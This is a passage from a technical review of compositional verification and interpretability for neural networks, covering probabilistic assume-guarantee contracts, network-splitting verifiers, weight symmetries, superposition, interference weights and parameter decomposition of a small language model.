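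Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, that contracts are insufficient if the interfaces between components do not preserve the meaning that the contracts depend on. Matching types and data formats doesn't guarantee that they do. For example, a message reporting a pedestrian ahead should also specify the coordinate system, the units, how long the observation is valid and how uncertain it is. If a conversion step drops the uncertainty, a planner may treat an uncertain observation as certain, even though the message has the right format and each component meets its own contract.

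The paper proposes a research programme without testing it, but the car example supports the argument. It also clarifies the role of the previous section's data labels. NeMo can detect a mismatch in sampling rates between two components, but a proof about either component's weights can't. Contracts and data labels rule out different mistakes, so a system needs both.

### Contracts that hold with a probability

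Many useful contracts do not always hold. A camera system that estimates distance will sometimes be wrong, and there may be no formula for predicting when. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines proofs with tests and gives each contract a lower bound on how often it holds.

If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold with a probability of at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, whether or not their failures are independent. For example, two parts that each work 99% of the time work together at least 98% of the time, because in the worst case their failures never coincide. The guaranteed probability falls with each added part, so a long chain needs very reliable components. Each test result also has a confidence level, and ScenicProver multiplies these levels, assuming that the evidence for each part was gathered independently. Two results at 99.9%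 confidence give a combined result at about 99.8%.

The main case study is an emergency braking system with a radar, a laser sensor and a camera. The radar is accurate if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser is accurate if there is no rain or snow. The system takes the median of the three distance readings, which is accurate whenever two of the readings are, even if the third is wrong. Vin and colleagues could therefore prove that the distance was accurate in the 35% of scenes where both the radar and the laser met their conditions, and they used all their simulation time on the other 65%.

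After eight hours of simulation, the divided analysis guaranteed that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of cases. Testing the whole system undivided gave 91.55% for the same time and confidence, a figure the divided analysis passed within 15 minutes. In a second case study, of a drone flying along a wall in the wind, the guarantees were 99.81% with the divided analysis and 99.61% without it.

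Most of this gain came from the researchers' assumptions. They took the sensor manufacturers' guarantees as given and assumed that full braking slows the car as expected at least 99% of the time. The camera was a simulated sensor that added a little random noise to the true distance, not a neural network. The study shows that contracts are a good way to use knowledge about the ordinary components around a network, but it doesn't show that a network's own contract is easy to establish.

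Writing the proofs may now be less of an obstacle. The proofs for the braking system took people a long time to write by hand. For the drone, the AI coding agent Claude Code wrote proofs of similar complexity in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates the statements to be proved and a theorem prover checks the proofs, so nobody has to trust the agent.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose similar contracts for agents based on language models. In their example, a caregiver tells a robot to visit three rooms, bring water where it is needed and avoid disturbing anyone at rest. One layer checks the robot's plan against its instructions and rules. Another checks the plan against the observed state of the building and blocks the visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The last layer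 limits the robot's movements as it carries out the plan. Each layer's guarantee serves as the next layer's assumption.

The probability that the whole chain works is the product of the layers' probabilities, each calculated on the condition that the earlier layers worked. Three layers at 99% each give about 97%. When only the separate probabilities are known, subtracting every layer's failure probability from 1 still gives a lower bound, but the bound is useless for unreliable layers. For three layers at 60%, it falls below zero. Bensalem and colleagues do not measure these probabilities for a real agent. They say this would be hard because an agent's successive actions depend on one another, so they aren't independent tests, and because conditions can drift after deployment. Their contracts apply to checks placed around the language model, not to its weights.

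### Whole networks and pieces of networks

Nearly all of these methods put one label on an entire network or on something larger. The tools encourage this. VNN-LIB, the standard language for writing queries for network verifiers, cannot express a property of a hidden neuron, according to Cordeiro and colleagues. In Vehicle's proofs, the theorem prover treats the network as a single function with no visible internal structure.

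Daggitt and colleagues defend that choice in their 2026 paper. They know of no practical system of this kind whose proof requires reasoning about a network's interior. If such a system did exist, they suspect that engineers could build it from several smaller networks, each with its own contract. This is a good answer for a controller with two inputs, where a formula describes the whole job, but it is less helpful for a large language model, which has no such formula. Zheng and colleagues advise against trying to prove such a model correct as a whole, and recommend putting the effort into the components around it.

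In *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025) put contracts inside a network to reduce the memory needed for verification. On a common family of image classifiers, two leading verifiers ran out of the 24 gigabytes of memory available once the network had more than nine blocks of layers. Their tool, CoVeNN, cuts the network into consecutive pieces and verifies them one at a time. Each piece's guarantee becomes the next piece's assumption, as in the rule for joining contracts. In tests on 7 networks and 140 properties, CoVeNN proved nearly seven times as many properties as the leading verifiers.

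No programmer writes the contracts between the pieces. CoVeNN has to find them, and a small example in the paper shows how. A network has two inputs, one between −2 and 2 and the other between −1 and 1, and the goal is to prove that its first output always exceeds its second. CoVeNN cuts the network in two at a point where two numbers pass between the halves:

| Step | First number | Second number | Result |
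|---|---|---|---|
| Quick range analysis | −5 to 5 | −10 to 10 | True, but too loose for the second half |
| Values seen in samples | −2 to 2 | −4 to 4 | Probably too tight to be true of every input |
| A guess in between | −3 to 3 | −5 to 5 | The verifier cannot prove it for the first half |
| The guess, loosened by the amount the verifier reports | −4 to 4 | −7 to 7 | True, and tight enough for the second half |

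The final label is a machine-proved contract on a group of trained weights, and it is strong enough to verify the whole network without examining both halves together. Under the replacement rule, an engineer could replace the first half with any piece that keeps the two numbers within −4 to 4 and −7 to 7, respectively, and the first output would still exceed the second.

A piece that ignores its inputs and always returns 0 and 0 would qualify. Swapping it in would preserve the proved property but lose almost everything else the network had learned. For the car this would not matter much, since the whole aim was to stay on the road and the contract captured that. The intervals inside CoVeNN's network, however, capture only what was needed for one proof. They don't specify what the two numbers represent or what the first half contributes to the network's other behaviour, and proving another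 property would generally require different intervals at the same cut.

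## Why a weight means little outside its own network

Sceptics doubt that any label on a group of weights could specify what its hidden numbers represent, because that depends on the layers on both sides. Two very small networks can show the problem.

### One function, several sets of weights

Networks A and B each have two inputs and two hidden units:

```
Network A:  h1 = relu(x1)    h2 = relu(x2)    output =  h1 − h2
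Network B:  h1 = relu(x2)    h2 = relu(x1)    output = −h1 + h2
```

For the input (3, 1), A computes 3 − 1 and B computes −1 + 3, so both return 2. They agree on every other input too, because B is A with its hidden units in the opposite order.

Suppose an engineer puts A's first layer into B. The layer outputs (3, 1), and B's output layer computes −3 + 1 = −2. A shape checker accepts the combination because both first layers take two numbers and return two numbers. A checker that compares intervals also accepts it, because if both inputs lie between 0 and 10, so does the value of every hidden unit in either network.

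The transplanted layer still computes exactly what it computed in A. But the first hidden number represents x1 in A and x2 in B, and the transplanted layer doesn't determine whether B's output layer takes x1 or x2 as its first input.

The size of a hidden number is a convention too. Multiply the incoming weight of A's first unit by 10 and its outgoing weight by 1/10:

```
h1 = relu(10·x1)    h2 = relu(x2)    output = h1/10 − h2
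```

For the input (3, 1), the hidden units are now 30 and 1, and the output is still 3 − 1 = 2. But if the engineer copies only the unit's new incoming weights into the original A, the output is 30 − 1 = 29. The failed swap between the hand-set and learned networks was a milder case of this mismatch in size.

### Reordering, rescaling and rotation

A symmetry here is a change to a network's weights that leaves its function the same. A hidden layer h = relu(W₁x + b₁) followed by y = W₂h + b₂ has symmetries that reorder its units and symmetries that rescale them. Reordering the units means reordering the rows of W₁, the entries of b₁ and the columns of W₂ in the same way. Rescaling a unit means multiplying its row of W₁ and its entry of b₁ by a positive number c, and dividing its column of W₂ by c. Rescaling leaves the function the same because relu(cz) = c · relu(z) for any positive c.

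A layer of d hidden units has d! orderings and d independent scaling factors, according to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026). The digit recogniser's 512 hidden units can be ordered in 512! ways, a number 1,167 digits long, and the network recognises digits equally well in every order.

The available symmetries depend on the nonlinear step, and Kozyra and Bronstein list several cases. With tanh, one can flip the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights. GELU, a smooth relative of relu that GPT-2 uses, allows reordering units but not rescaling their weights.

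Rotation mixes hidden numbers instead of reordering them, and it preserves the output only where no nonlinear step intervenes. Without its relu, network A has the hidden vector (x1, x2) and the output h1 − h2. A quarter turn changes the hidden vector to (−x2, x1), and the output weights must turn with it, so the output becomes h1 + h2. For the input (3, 1), this gives −1 + 3 = 2, as before. With the relu, the hidden vector (−1, 3) becomes (0, 3), and the output is 3 instead of 2.

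Transformers often apply two weight matrices with no nonlinear step between them. For example, an attention head determines which tokens to attend to by multiplying a query vector and a key vector, and only their product affects the result. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) explains that one can therefore multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix and cancel the change in the key matrix. In GPT-2 Small, these vectors have length 64, so the invertible matrix has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries to choose for each head. The matrices that determine what information the head moves have the same freedom. An individual entry in any of these matrices can take almost any value without changing the network's behaviour, as long as other entries change to compensate.

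*ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, notes that the residual stream can be rotated freely only if the embeddings, every layer and the final output matrix all use the same rotation. The blocks of a model therefore share a coordinate system that no single block determines, which is one reason a block from one trained transformer is unlikely to work in another.

*Model Unmerging* (2025) presents MergeLock, a method that applies such transformations to a model before its owner shares it. The model behaves as before, but others can no longer usefully merge its weights with another model's.

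Relu networks also have symmetries that exist only when the weights happen to take particular values. If two hidden units always have the same output, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so 3 and 5 work as well as 8 and 0. The label "this unit contributes nothing" would be true of the second unit when the weights are 8 and 0 but false when they are 3 and 5, although the network computes the same function either way. Zhao and colleagues report that mathematicians have proved that, under certain conditions, reordering and sign flips are the only symmetries of tanh networks. The full list for relu networks is more complicated.

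### What remains after undoing the symmetries

A defender of labels can reply that these differences are only matters of convention. If two trained networks differ only in order, scale and rotation, someone could convert one to the other's conventions and transfer the labels.

Li and Shen (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*. They blended two separately trained models with the same architecture by averaging their weights in varying proportions. If corresponding weights have similar functions, the blends should work about as well as the originals. Li and Shen measured the loss barrier, which is the loss of the worst blend minus the average loss of the two originals. For language models, the barrier is measured in nats, and each extra nat means that the model gives the correct next token a probability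 about 2.7 times smaller on (geometric) average.

For two copies of Pythia-160M, an openly available language model, the barrier was 6.28 nats, which makes the correct token more than 500 times less probable. Li and Shen then tried to align the copies using symmetries. Matching the weights by numerical similarity lowered the barrier only to 6.04. When they instead adjusted the rotations and similar transformations by gradient descent to reduce the blends' loss on text, the barrier fell to 0.18. The same procedure lowered it from 4.60 to 0.23 for a version with a billion weights.

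These adjustments never change what either original model computes, so incompatible conventions must account for most of the barrier in these models. This supports the bookkeeping view, but only to a limited extent. The procedure has so many adjustable numbers that two models may blend well even if their matched units do different jobs. The barrier also remained much higher for OLMo-7B, another open model, and Li and Shen suspect that training data, starting values and other details of training contribute. The translation itself came from running the models on text, because comparing the weights alone had achieved almost nothing.

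In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, the independent researcher McCann (2026) compared nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m. McCann fitted a sparse autoencoder to one copy, learning a dictionary of features that can be combined a few at a time to approximate each internal vector. In most layers, this dictionary reconstructed another copy's vectors less accurately than predicting the average vector every time. After a single rotation, fitted on one batch of text, it recovered between 85% and 99% of the variation. The rotations looked statistically like random ones, as expected if training doesn't favor any coordinate system for the residual stream.

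McCann concludes that the copies compute the same function in rotated coordinates, but some of the paper's own results suggest this claim is too strong. In a smaller model, random noise with the same average and covariance as the real vectors scored 94% to 98% on the reconstruction test, so a good score doesn't show that two models use the same features. A stricter test measures whether each feature is active at the same points in the text in both models. For the Pythia copies, the average correlation was near zero before the rotation and only 0.25 to 0.44 after it.

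McCann also compared the weights of copies of the smaller model, a two-layer transformer that checks sequences of brackets. The copies had identical input and output weights and behaved almost identically. McCann searched over reorderings, rescalings and rotations for the best match between them, but the worst-matching matrix still had a mean squared error of 0.26 to 0.30, against a threshold of 0.001 that McCann had set in advance. The effects of removing components from one copy correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69 with the effects of removing the matching components from another. So two networks can do the same task with weights that differ by more than reordering, rescaling and rotation, and a component labeled by its function in one network may not have an exact counterpart in the other.

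Coordinates also shift during training. A dictionary from an early checkpoint of one Pythia copy failed on that copy's final checkpoint, and a rotation repaired much but not all of the damage.

### Several features in one neuron

Even within one trained network, a single number in a hidden layer often has no single meaning, because networks represent many more features than they have dimensions. The features are therefore stored in overlapping form, which is called superposition.

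Three features can share two dimensions if the network represents them as arrows 120 degrees apart:

```
feature 1: (1, 0)    feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)    feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)
```

To read a feature, the network multiplies the stored vector by that feature's arrow, coordinate by coordinate, adds the results and applies relu. When only feature 1 is present, the three sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Relu sets the negative sums to zero, so the reading is correct. When features 1 and 2 are both present, the stored vector is (0.5, 0.87) and the sums are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the network detects the right two features but at half their proper strength.

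So superposition causes no mistakes in this example when features occur one at a time. If each feature occurs in 2% of inputs, independently of the others, a given pair occurs together in only 0.04%. A training procedure that minimises average error will therefore store another feature even if doing so causes a rare mistake.

The first coordinate in the example is 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for each of the others, so it helps represent all three. Similarly, a neuron might respond to several unrelated things, and its outgoing weights then affect how the network treats each of them. Someone who transplanted the neuron for one feature would also bring along parts of the others, without the other neurons that normally distinguish them.

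The overlap also affects the connections between features. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, a preliminary note from researchers at the AI company Anthropic, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then recover them. Ideally, each feature would affect only its own output. But 100 arrows in 20 dimensions can't all be at right angles, so each feature also has small, unwanted connections to the outputs of others, called interference weights, like the −0.5s above.

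The researchers trained a second network from a different random start and compared the two. The wanted connections were clearly positive in both, while the unwanted ones in one network were unrelated to those in the other. This is encouraging for labels because it suggests that part of what a network learns doesn't depend on chance. But the size of a connection isn't always enough to identify that part. In a more realistic example, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the wanted and unwanted connections overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones would have removed some of the real circuit and kept some of the noise.

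### Weight entanglement

Superposition is about how a network stores features. Chindemi and Grewe describe a related problem with the weights that carry out its functions. They call it weight entanglement when different parts of a function depend on overlapping sets of weights, so that nobody can reliably identify, select or modify the weights for one part alone.

A small example shows what this means. Suppose a network has to report two quantities, p and q, where neither is negative and p is at least as large as q. Here are two ways to do it:

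```
Separate:   h1 = relu(p)       h2 = relu(q)       outputs: h1  and  h2
Entangled:  h1 = relu(p + q)   h2 = relu(p − q)   outputs: (h1 + h2)/2  and  (h1 − h2)/2
```

With p = 3 and q = 1, both networks output 3 and 1. Removing h1 from the separate network changes its outputs to 0 and 1, so only p is wrong. Removing h1 from the entangled network changes its outputs to 1 and −1, so both are wrong. Doubling the incoming weights of h1 also changes only p in the separate network, which outputs 6 and 1, but changes both values in the entangled network, which outputs 5 and 3.

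Chindemi and Grewe compare the problem to an electric motor in which every part contributes to every function. A mechanic can replace a worn bearing in an ordinary motor, but any repair to this one would mean retuning the whole machine.

The property they want instead is functional parameter identifiability. A network has it if each functional component corresponds to an identifiable set of weights, if that correspondence is stable across contexts, and if experiments on the weights confirm it. Suppose a network for video both identifies objects and estimates their motion, and researchers think they have found the weights for motion. The test would go roughly as follows:

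1. Remove those weights. Motion estimates should get much worse, and object identification should survive.
2. Update only those weights to correct a motion error. The motion estimates should change, with little effect on anything else.
3. Repeat this in different scenes. Motion should depend on largely the same weights each time.

If the network selects different weights for different inputs, researchers also have to check that a change in how it selects them hasn't sent unrelated inputs to different weights. The outputs for those inputs could change even if every weight stayed the same.

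This is a good account of what a role label such as "estimates motion" would have to mean. It doesn't require two networks to have the same weights, because Chindemi and Grewe accept that equivalent versions of a component can differ internally. Network A and its rescaled version could both meet it. Entanglement is therefore a separate obstacle from the symmetries, and translating an entangled network into another network's conventions would leave it entangled.

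Chindemi and Grewe do not object to sharing itself. A motion component that serves many tasks is useful if researchers can find and change it. They also caution against inferring entanglement from superposition alone, since an overlap between two features doesn't establish which weights produce or use them.

It is harder to say how entangled real networks are. Chindemi and Grewe's paper sets out a position and reports no new experiment that measures entanglement. The evidence they cite is mostly indirect: training on a new task can damage performance on an old one, and editing one fact can alter others. One of their cases suggests a different explanation for some of this damage. After further training had suppressed some of a language model's abilities, researchers partly recovered them by translating the prompts into another language. The weights behind those abilities had apparently survived,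 but the model had stopped using them for the original prompts. Chindemi and Grewe describe an architecture called Vector Networks as a first example of a network with separately selectable parts.

### Connections the model would be better without

Labels might work better on products of weights than on individual weights, which depend heavily on convention. In network A, the path from x1 through h1 to the output has strength 1 × 1 = 1. After the rescaling, its strength is 10 × 1/10, which is still 1. Reordering the hidden units doesn't change it either. Li and Shen use the same fact to match attention heads between models, comparing products of matrices instead of the matrices themselves.

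A virtual weight is a product of this kind that gives the direct effect of one interpretable unit on another through the matrices between them. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, another Anthropic study, calculated all the virtual weights of a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The model has a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Each of its MLP neurons probably serves several features, so they replaced the MLP block with a transcoder, which learns to reproduce the block's output using 4,096 features that are easier to interpret.

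The units are then tokens, positions in the text, features and possible next tokens. Listing every direct connection among them, including those through each of the four attention heads, gives about 331 million virtual weights. Training did not set these independently. For instance, only about 2.1 million learned numbers determine the 16.8 million direct connections from input tokens to output tokens, so strengthening one connection inevitably alters others. For the same reason, no edit to the original model removes just one virtual weight, so an engineer couldn't cut one out and reuse it.

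For example, after "IN" in the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model correctly predicts "E". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" is to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this connection affects a prediction, it makes it worse. Attention most strongly supports "ely", and the MLP block most strongly supports "ATION". The model still predicts "E" because every path supports it fairly strongly. A label that recorded only the token each path supports most would therefore omit the correct answer.

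Turner and colleagues therefore measure two things about each virtual weight. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much the model's output probabilities change without it. Its helpfulness is the average increase in the loss when they remove it, so a harmful weight has a negative score. For a virtual weight w that leads directly to an output token, the effectiveness is:

```
½ · w² · average of [ s² · p · (1 − p) ]
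```

Here s is how active the source is (1 when the input token is present, otherwise 0), and p is the probability that the model gives to the output token. When the source is present, a weight of 2 towards a token with a probability of one in a million scores 0.000002. A weight of 0.5 towards a token with a probability of 20% scores 0.02, which makes the smaller weight 10,000 times as effective.

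The connection to "utions", for example, is around a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths almost always outweigh it. Ranking the weights by effectiveness removes "utions" from the top and puts "E" second, after "T".

The formula also shows why a virtual weight can't be labelled in isolation. Its value w is fixed, but p depends on every other path in the model, and the average depends on the text. The same connection could be negligible in this model and harmful in one where other paths didn't outweigh it.

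Large connections can even cancel each other. One feature in the model responds mainly to line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive inputs come from the token's position in the text, but a second set of position inputs, arriving through attention, falls by almost the same amount as the first rises, so their sum is nearly constant. The first set alone would suggest that the feature depends on position. Separate labels for the two sets would omit the relation between them, as the intervals in range analysis did for h1 − h2.

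### How much of the model is interference

If most virtual weights were interference, researchers could remove them and read the model's circuits from the rest. Turner and colleagues tried this, starting with the least effective weights:

| Virtual weights removed | Virtual weights left | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 nats |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 nats |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 nats |

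The researchers round the last figure up to 0.1. The losses are small, since 0.07 nats makes the correct token only about 7% less probable on average. But the 50 million connections far outnumber the 2.9 million parameters they came from. When the researchers kept only 1% of the virtual weights, roughly the number of parameters in the original model, the model's predictions became much worse.

A better way of choosing the weights probably wouldn't help much. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Even after excluding weights whose benefit could be due to chance, tens of percent of the sample remained, which implies tens of millions of helpful weights in the whole model. But the benefit is concentrated, with an estimated 2.4% of the virtual weights (about 8 million) accounting for 90% of the total helpfulness and 13.6% (about 45 million) accounting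 for 99%.

Filtering by effectiveness also doesn't fully separate helpful weights from harmful ones. The most effective weights were helpful, but those in the middle of the range included both kinds. For a feature that responds to the ends of French words, for example, some of the most harmful weights were about as effective as helpful ones.

The model is a deliberately easy case. It has one layer, no normalisation and no biases, and of its three kinds of unit, two (input and output tokens) need no interpretation. Its loss was still falling when training stopped, which could matter because interference in the toy networks of Olah and colleagues looked different after full training. The transcoder leaves an error that the scores don't cover, and some of its features still respond to several things. Turner and colleagues expect the attention heads to have mixed roles too. They estimated the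 effect of removing each weight separately, so the helpfulness scores don't fully predict what happens when millions of weights are removed at once. The calculation takes a lot of computation even for this model and would not scale to the largest ones. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, Anthropic's researchers had already found many virtual weights whose two ends were never active together across millions of tokens, but they had not tested whether these were interference.

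### What a label for every context would need

Some labels hold in every context, like "returns 1.8 times its input plus 32" for the temperature layer, but they leave out the unit's role. Kozyra and Bronstein's types are more useful and equally general, because their compiler derives them from a model's code without using the weights' values. For GPT-2 Small, the compiler finds 301 separate coordinate spaces, and any consistent reordering within them leaves the function unchanged, whatever the weights are. Applied to network A, such types record that the first layer's outputs and the second layer's inputs form one space, but not that its first coordinate stands for x1, because that depends on the weights.

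A label could include this missing information. If A's first layer had the label "x1 first, x2 second, both at their original size", and B's output layer had the label "expects x2 first", a checker would reject the bad combination. The label takes one line for two hidden units. For a residual stream of 768 dimensions that holds thousands of overlapping features, it would need to list the direction and scale of each feature, and another training run would generally require a different list. Engineers can avoid some of this work by fitting an adapter between two networks, or by using networks trained from a common checkpoint, which start with the same conventions.

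Interference makes labels even harder to choose, because different users need different things from a label. Someone who wants to understand the model can leave out the connection from "IN" to "utions", since it plays no useful role, but a proof has to include it because there may be unusual inputs on which nothing outweighs it. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference is one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. They think it quite likely that alignment research can concentrate on the real weights, but they are not fully convinced. Verification has to cover interference as well, so its labels for a trained component will tend to be longer and less readable than a description of what the component is for.

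### The case for a better basis

In the entangled network that outputs p and q, each hidden unit mixes the two quantities, but the combinations (h1 + h2)/2 and (h1 − h2)/2 separate them perfectly. Large networks may also have distinct parts that don't correspond to individual units. If so, the failure of labels on neurons and single weights is only weak evidence against labels on better-chosen units.

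Turner and colleagues suspect that the remaining tens of millions of helpful weights reflect the use of individual tokens and features as units, and that the same model could be much simpler if described with a different set of units, or basis. For instance, tokens that end a word tend to be followed by tokens that begin one. With 1,000 tokens of each kind, describing this rule token by token takes a million connections, while describing it in terms of the two groups takes one connection and two lists of members.

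Nobody has yet found such a basis for this model, so the reply is more a research programme than a result. Researchers could at least use effectiveness and helpfulness to recognise a good basis, in which they could discard nearly all the connections and lose very little. They can search for such units directly by splitting trained weights into parameter components, although Turner and colleagues expect those components to interfere with one another too.

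Some sharing might also survive any change of basis. Olah and colleagues imagine a network that stores two features on a single axis, one as positive numbers and the other as negative numbers. If the network has to double both, a single weight of 2 is enough, so there are no separate weights to isolate. An engineer who raises that weight to 3 to change one feature also triples the other.

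## Splitting trained weights into components that can be labelled

In the entangled network that outputs p and q, each hidden unit mixes the two quantities, but the weights can be divided in a way that separates them. The first layer computes h1 = relu(p + q) and h2 = relu(p − q). Its weight matrix W is the sum of two simpler matrices, P and Q:

```
W = [1   1]      P = [1  0]      Q = [0   1]
    [1  −1]          [1  0]          [0  −1]
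```

P takes only p as input and adds it to both hidden units. Q takes only q, adds it to one unit and subtracts it from the other. With p = 3 and q = 1, doubling Q changes the outputs from 3 and 1 to 3 and 2, so an engineer can change the output for q alone, whereas doubling the incoming weights of one hidden unit changed both outputs. The separation is imperfect. When P is removed, the outputs are ½ and ½ instead of 0 and 1, because the relu sets to zero a negative number that the output layer needs.

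P and Q are rank-one matrices, so each has a single read direction v and a single write direction u. For an input x, a rank-one matrix returns (v · x) · u, which is u scaled by how much of v the input contains.

Bushnaq and colleagues look for pieces like these in trained language models. They assume that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input, since otherwise nobody could divide it into separable parts. For example, a piece has no effect when the incoming vector has no component along the piece's read direction. They concede in a footnote that their assumption requires such mechanisms to exist outside toy networks.

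Unlike the transcoder features that Turner and colleagues used, the pieces of a weight matrix remain part of the original network, and any selection of them is a set of weights that the same architecture can run.

### Four requirements

A matrix has infinitely many decompositions into rank-one pieces, and most of them are meaningless. The method of Bushnaq and colleagues, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), searches for one that meets four requirements:

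- The pieces add up to the original matrix. A remainder term covers whatever they miss, and training pushes it towards zero.
- The network needs as few pieces as possible on any one input.
- Removing the unneeded pieces, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
- Each piece is simple.

The method can split a matrix into more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. This lets it separate features in superposition, which also outnumber the dimensions that hold them.

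A rank-one piece may still not be simple enough. The researchers noticed that some seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when the reading along v was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. VPD therefore penalizes frequent use, so that the penalty for one piece that matters half the time is larger than the combined penalty for two pieces that each matter a quarter of the time. The penalty can't help in the case Olah and colleagues imagined, where two features share one axis and a single weight doubles both, because every piece that reads that axis acts on both features.

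VPD works on one matrix at a time, so a mechanism that spans several matrices has a piece in each. Bushnaq and colleagues call the pieces subcomponents and group them into full parameter components by how often they matter together. They rarely used the groups, because most pieces made sense individually.

### One training step

VPD trains the pieces together with a second network, which estimates how important each piece is at each token. An importance of 0 means that the piece is removable there, and an importance of 1 means that it has to stay intact. One training step goes as follows:

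1. The original model processes 64 passages of 512 tokens. The program records its predictions and the vectors that enter each weight matrix.
2. The importance network takes these vectors and gives every piece an importance g, between 0 and 1, at every token.
3. The program draws a random number r between 0 and 1 for each piece and multiplies the piece by g + (1 − g) · r. It then measures how far the predictions move from the original ones.
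4. The program repeats the measurement with values of r chosen to do damage. It starts from the values left over from the previous step, calculates how the error would change with each one, and moves each in the direction that increases the error, without leaving the range from 0 to 1. It makes three such moves.
5. The program adjusts the pieces and the importance network to reduce both errors. It also reduces three penalties: on total importance, on frequent use and on the size of the remainder. The original weights stay fixed.

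If g is 1, the multiplier is 1 whatever r is, so the piece stays intact. If g is 0, the multiplier is r, and the piece could be absent, intact or anything in between. The penalty on importance pushes every g towards 0, while the two errors push it back up wherever the model depends on the piece. Training took 400,000 steps.

### Why random removal was too weak a test

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) had used only the random test. Its method, SPD, replaced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), in which each component took as much memory as the whole network. APD's users also had to guess how many components would be active on each input, and the method estimated importance from gradients, which often poorly predict what happens when a part is removed. SPD recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models, including two that had been almost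 unmanageable with APD.

Random removal can miss combinations of pieces that cause large errors. Suppose the importance network marks 100 pieces as unneeded, but half of them each raise some output by 0.1 and the other half each lower it by 0.1. These effects cancel when all the pieces are present, and nearly cancel with random multipliers, which give a typical error of about 0.3. But keeping the 50 pieces that raise the output and removing the 50 that lower it produces an error of 5. Random draws will practically never find that combination, but a search that follows the gradient finds it at once.

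When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without the adversarial step, a search could find supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal made the reconstruction worse than random.

An unrestricted search, however, would be too strict, because almost every piece would count as needed. In a network with superposition, every inactive circuit adds a little interference, and on any single input the search could keep the positive interference and remove the negative. When evaluating a decomposition, the researchers therefore make the search use the same removals for every passage in a batch. Interference varies from one passage to the next, so removals that exploit it in one passage have little effect in the others, while a systematic fault shows up in many passages at once.

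### Results on a small language model

The researchers applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million of those parameters, and left out the matrix that converts tokens to vectors and back. VPD could use up to 38,912 pieces but used 9,972. On average, 205 of them matter at each token.

| Version of the model | Loss (nats) | Share of the original training that reaches this loss |
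|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

In the last row, about 2% of the pieces reproduce the model well enough that the correct token is only about a fifth less probable on average. The percentages on the right are a harsher measure, because most of the drop in a language model's loss happens early in training. By that measure, the selected pieces perform like the original model 12% of the way through training.

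The adversarial results are much weaker. The ablated model's predictions diverge from the original's by 0.83 nats after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 25 after 160. A model that gave every token the same probability would diverge by at most 10.8 nats, so removing some combinations of "unneeded" pieces leaves the model far worse than blind guessing. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, given the problem with interference, but they expect that better search methods could make decompositions substantially more robust.

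They also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLP blocks at once. For a given number of active parts, VPD raised the loss less, whichever of three ways they used to count the parts. But the comparison favoured VPD, because it trains on the model's final predictions, whereas ordinary transcoders train to match each layer's output. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final predictions too, some did better than VPD, raising the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

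Those transcoders did well only under the conditions they were trained in. Transcoders trained on vectors from the original model raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when they received vectors from the other transcoders instead. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in every condition. For labelling parts, this stability matters more than the best score, because a part that works only alongside particular errors in the parts before it can't have a label of its own.

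VPD also uses a fairly stable number of components. When the researchers varied the number available from half to four times the original, VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count from the one above. Transcoders used nearly all the features available to them. In one comparison, 57% of the features in a small transcoder had more than one match in a larger one, which suggests that the larger one had split them. The corresponding figure for VPD was 2.7%.

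### Pieces that span several attention heads

VPD splits an attention layer's query and key matrices into sums of pieces, so a head's score for a pair of tokens becomes a sum over pairs of pieces. The model's second attention layer uses 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces, which makes 720 pairs to examine in each head.

One of these pairs directs attention to recent tokens. Its query piece matters at 96.7% of tokens and its key piece at 99.8%. Researchers would usually assign this behaviour to a single "previous-token head". One of the layer's six heads fits that description best, but it gives only about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and both pieces have substantial weights in other heads too. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that normally attends to them strongly, while removing any other query piece made no distinguishable difference.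 The label "previous-token" therefore fits this pair better than it fits that head.

The same query piece also works with a different key piece, which responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they direct attention to the last boundary in the text. So one piece can take part in several behaviours, depending on which piece it is paired with.

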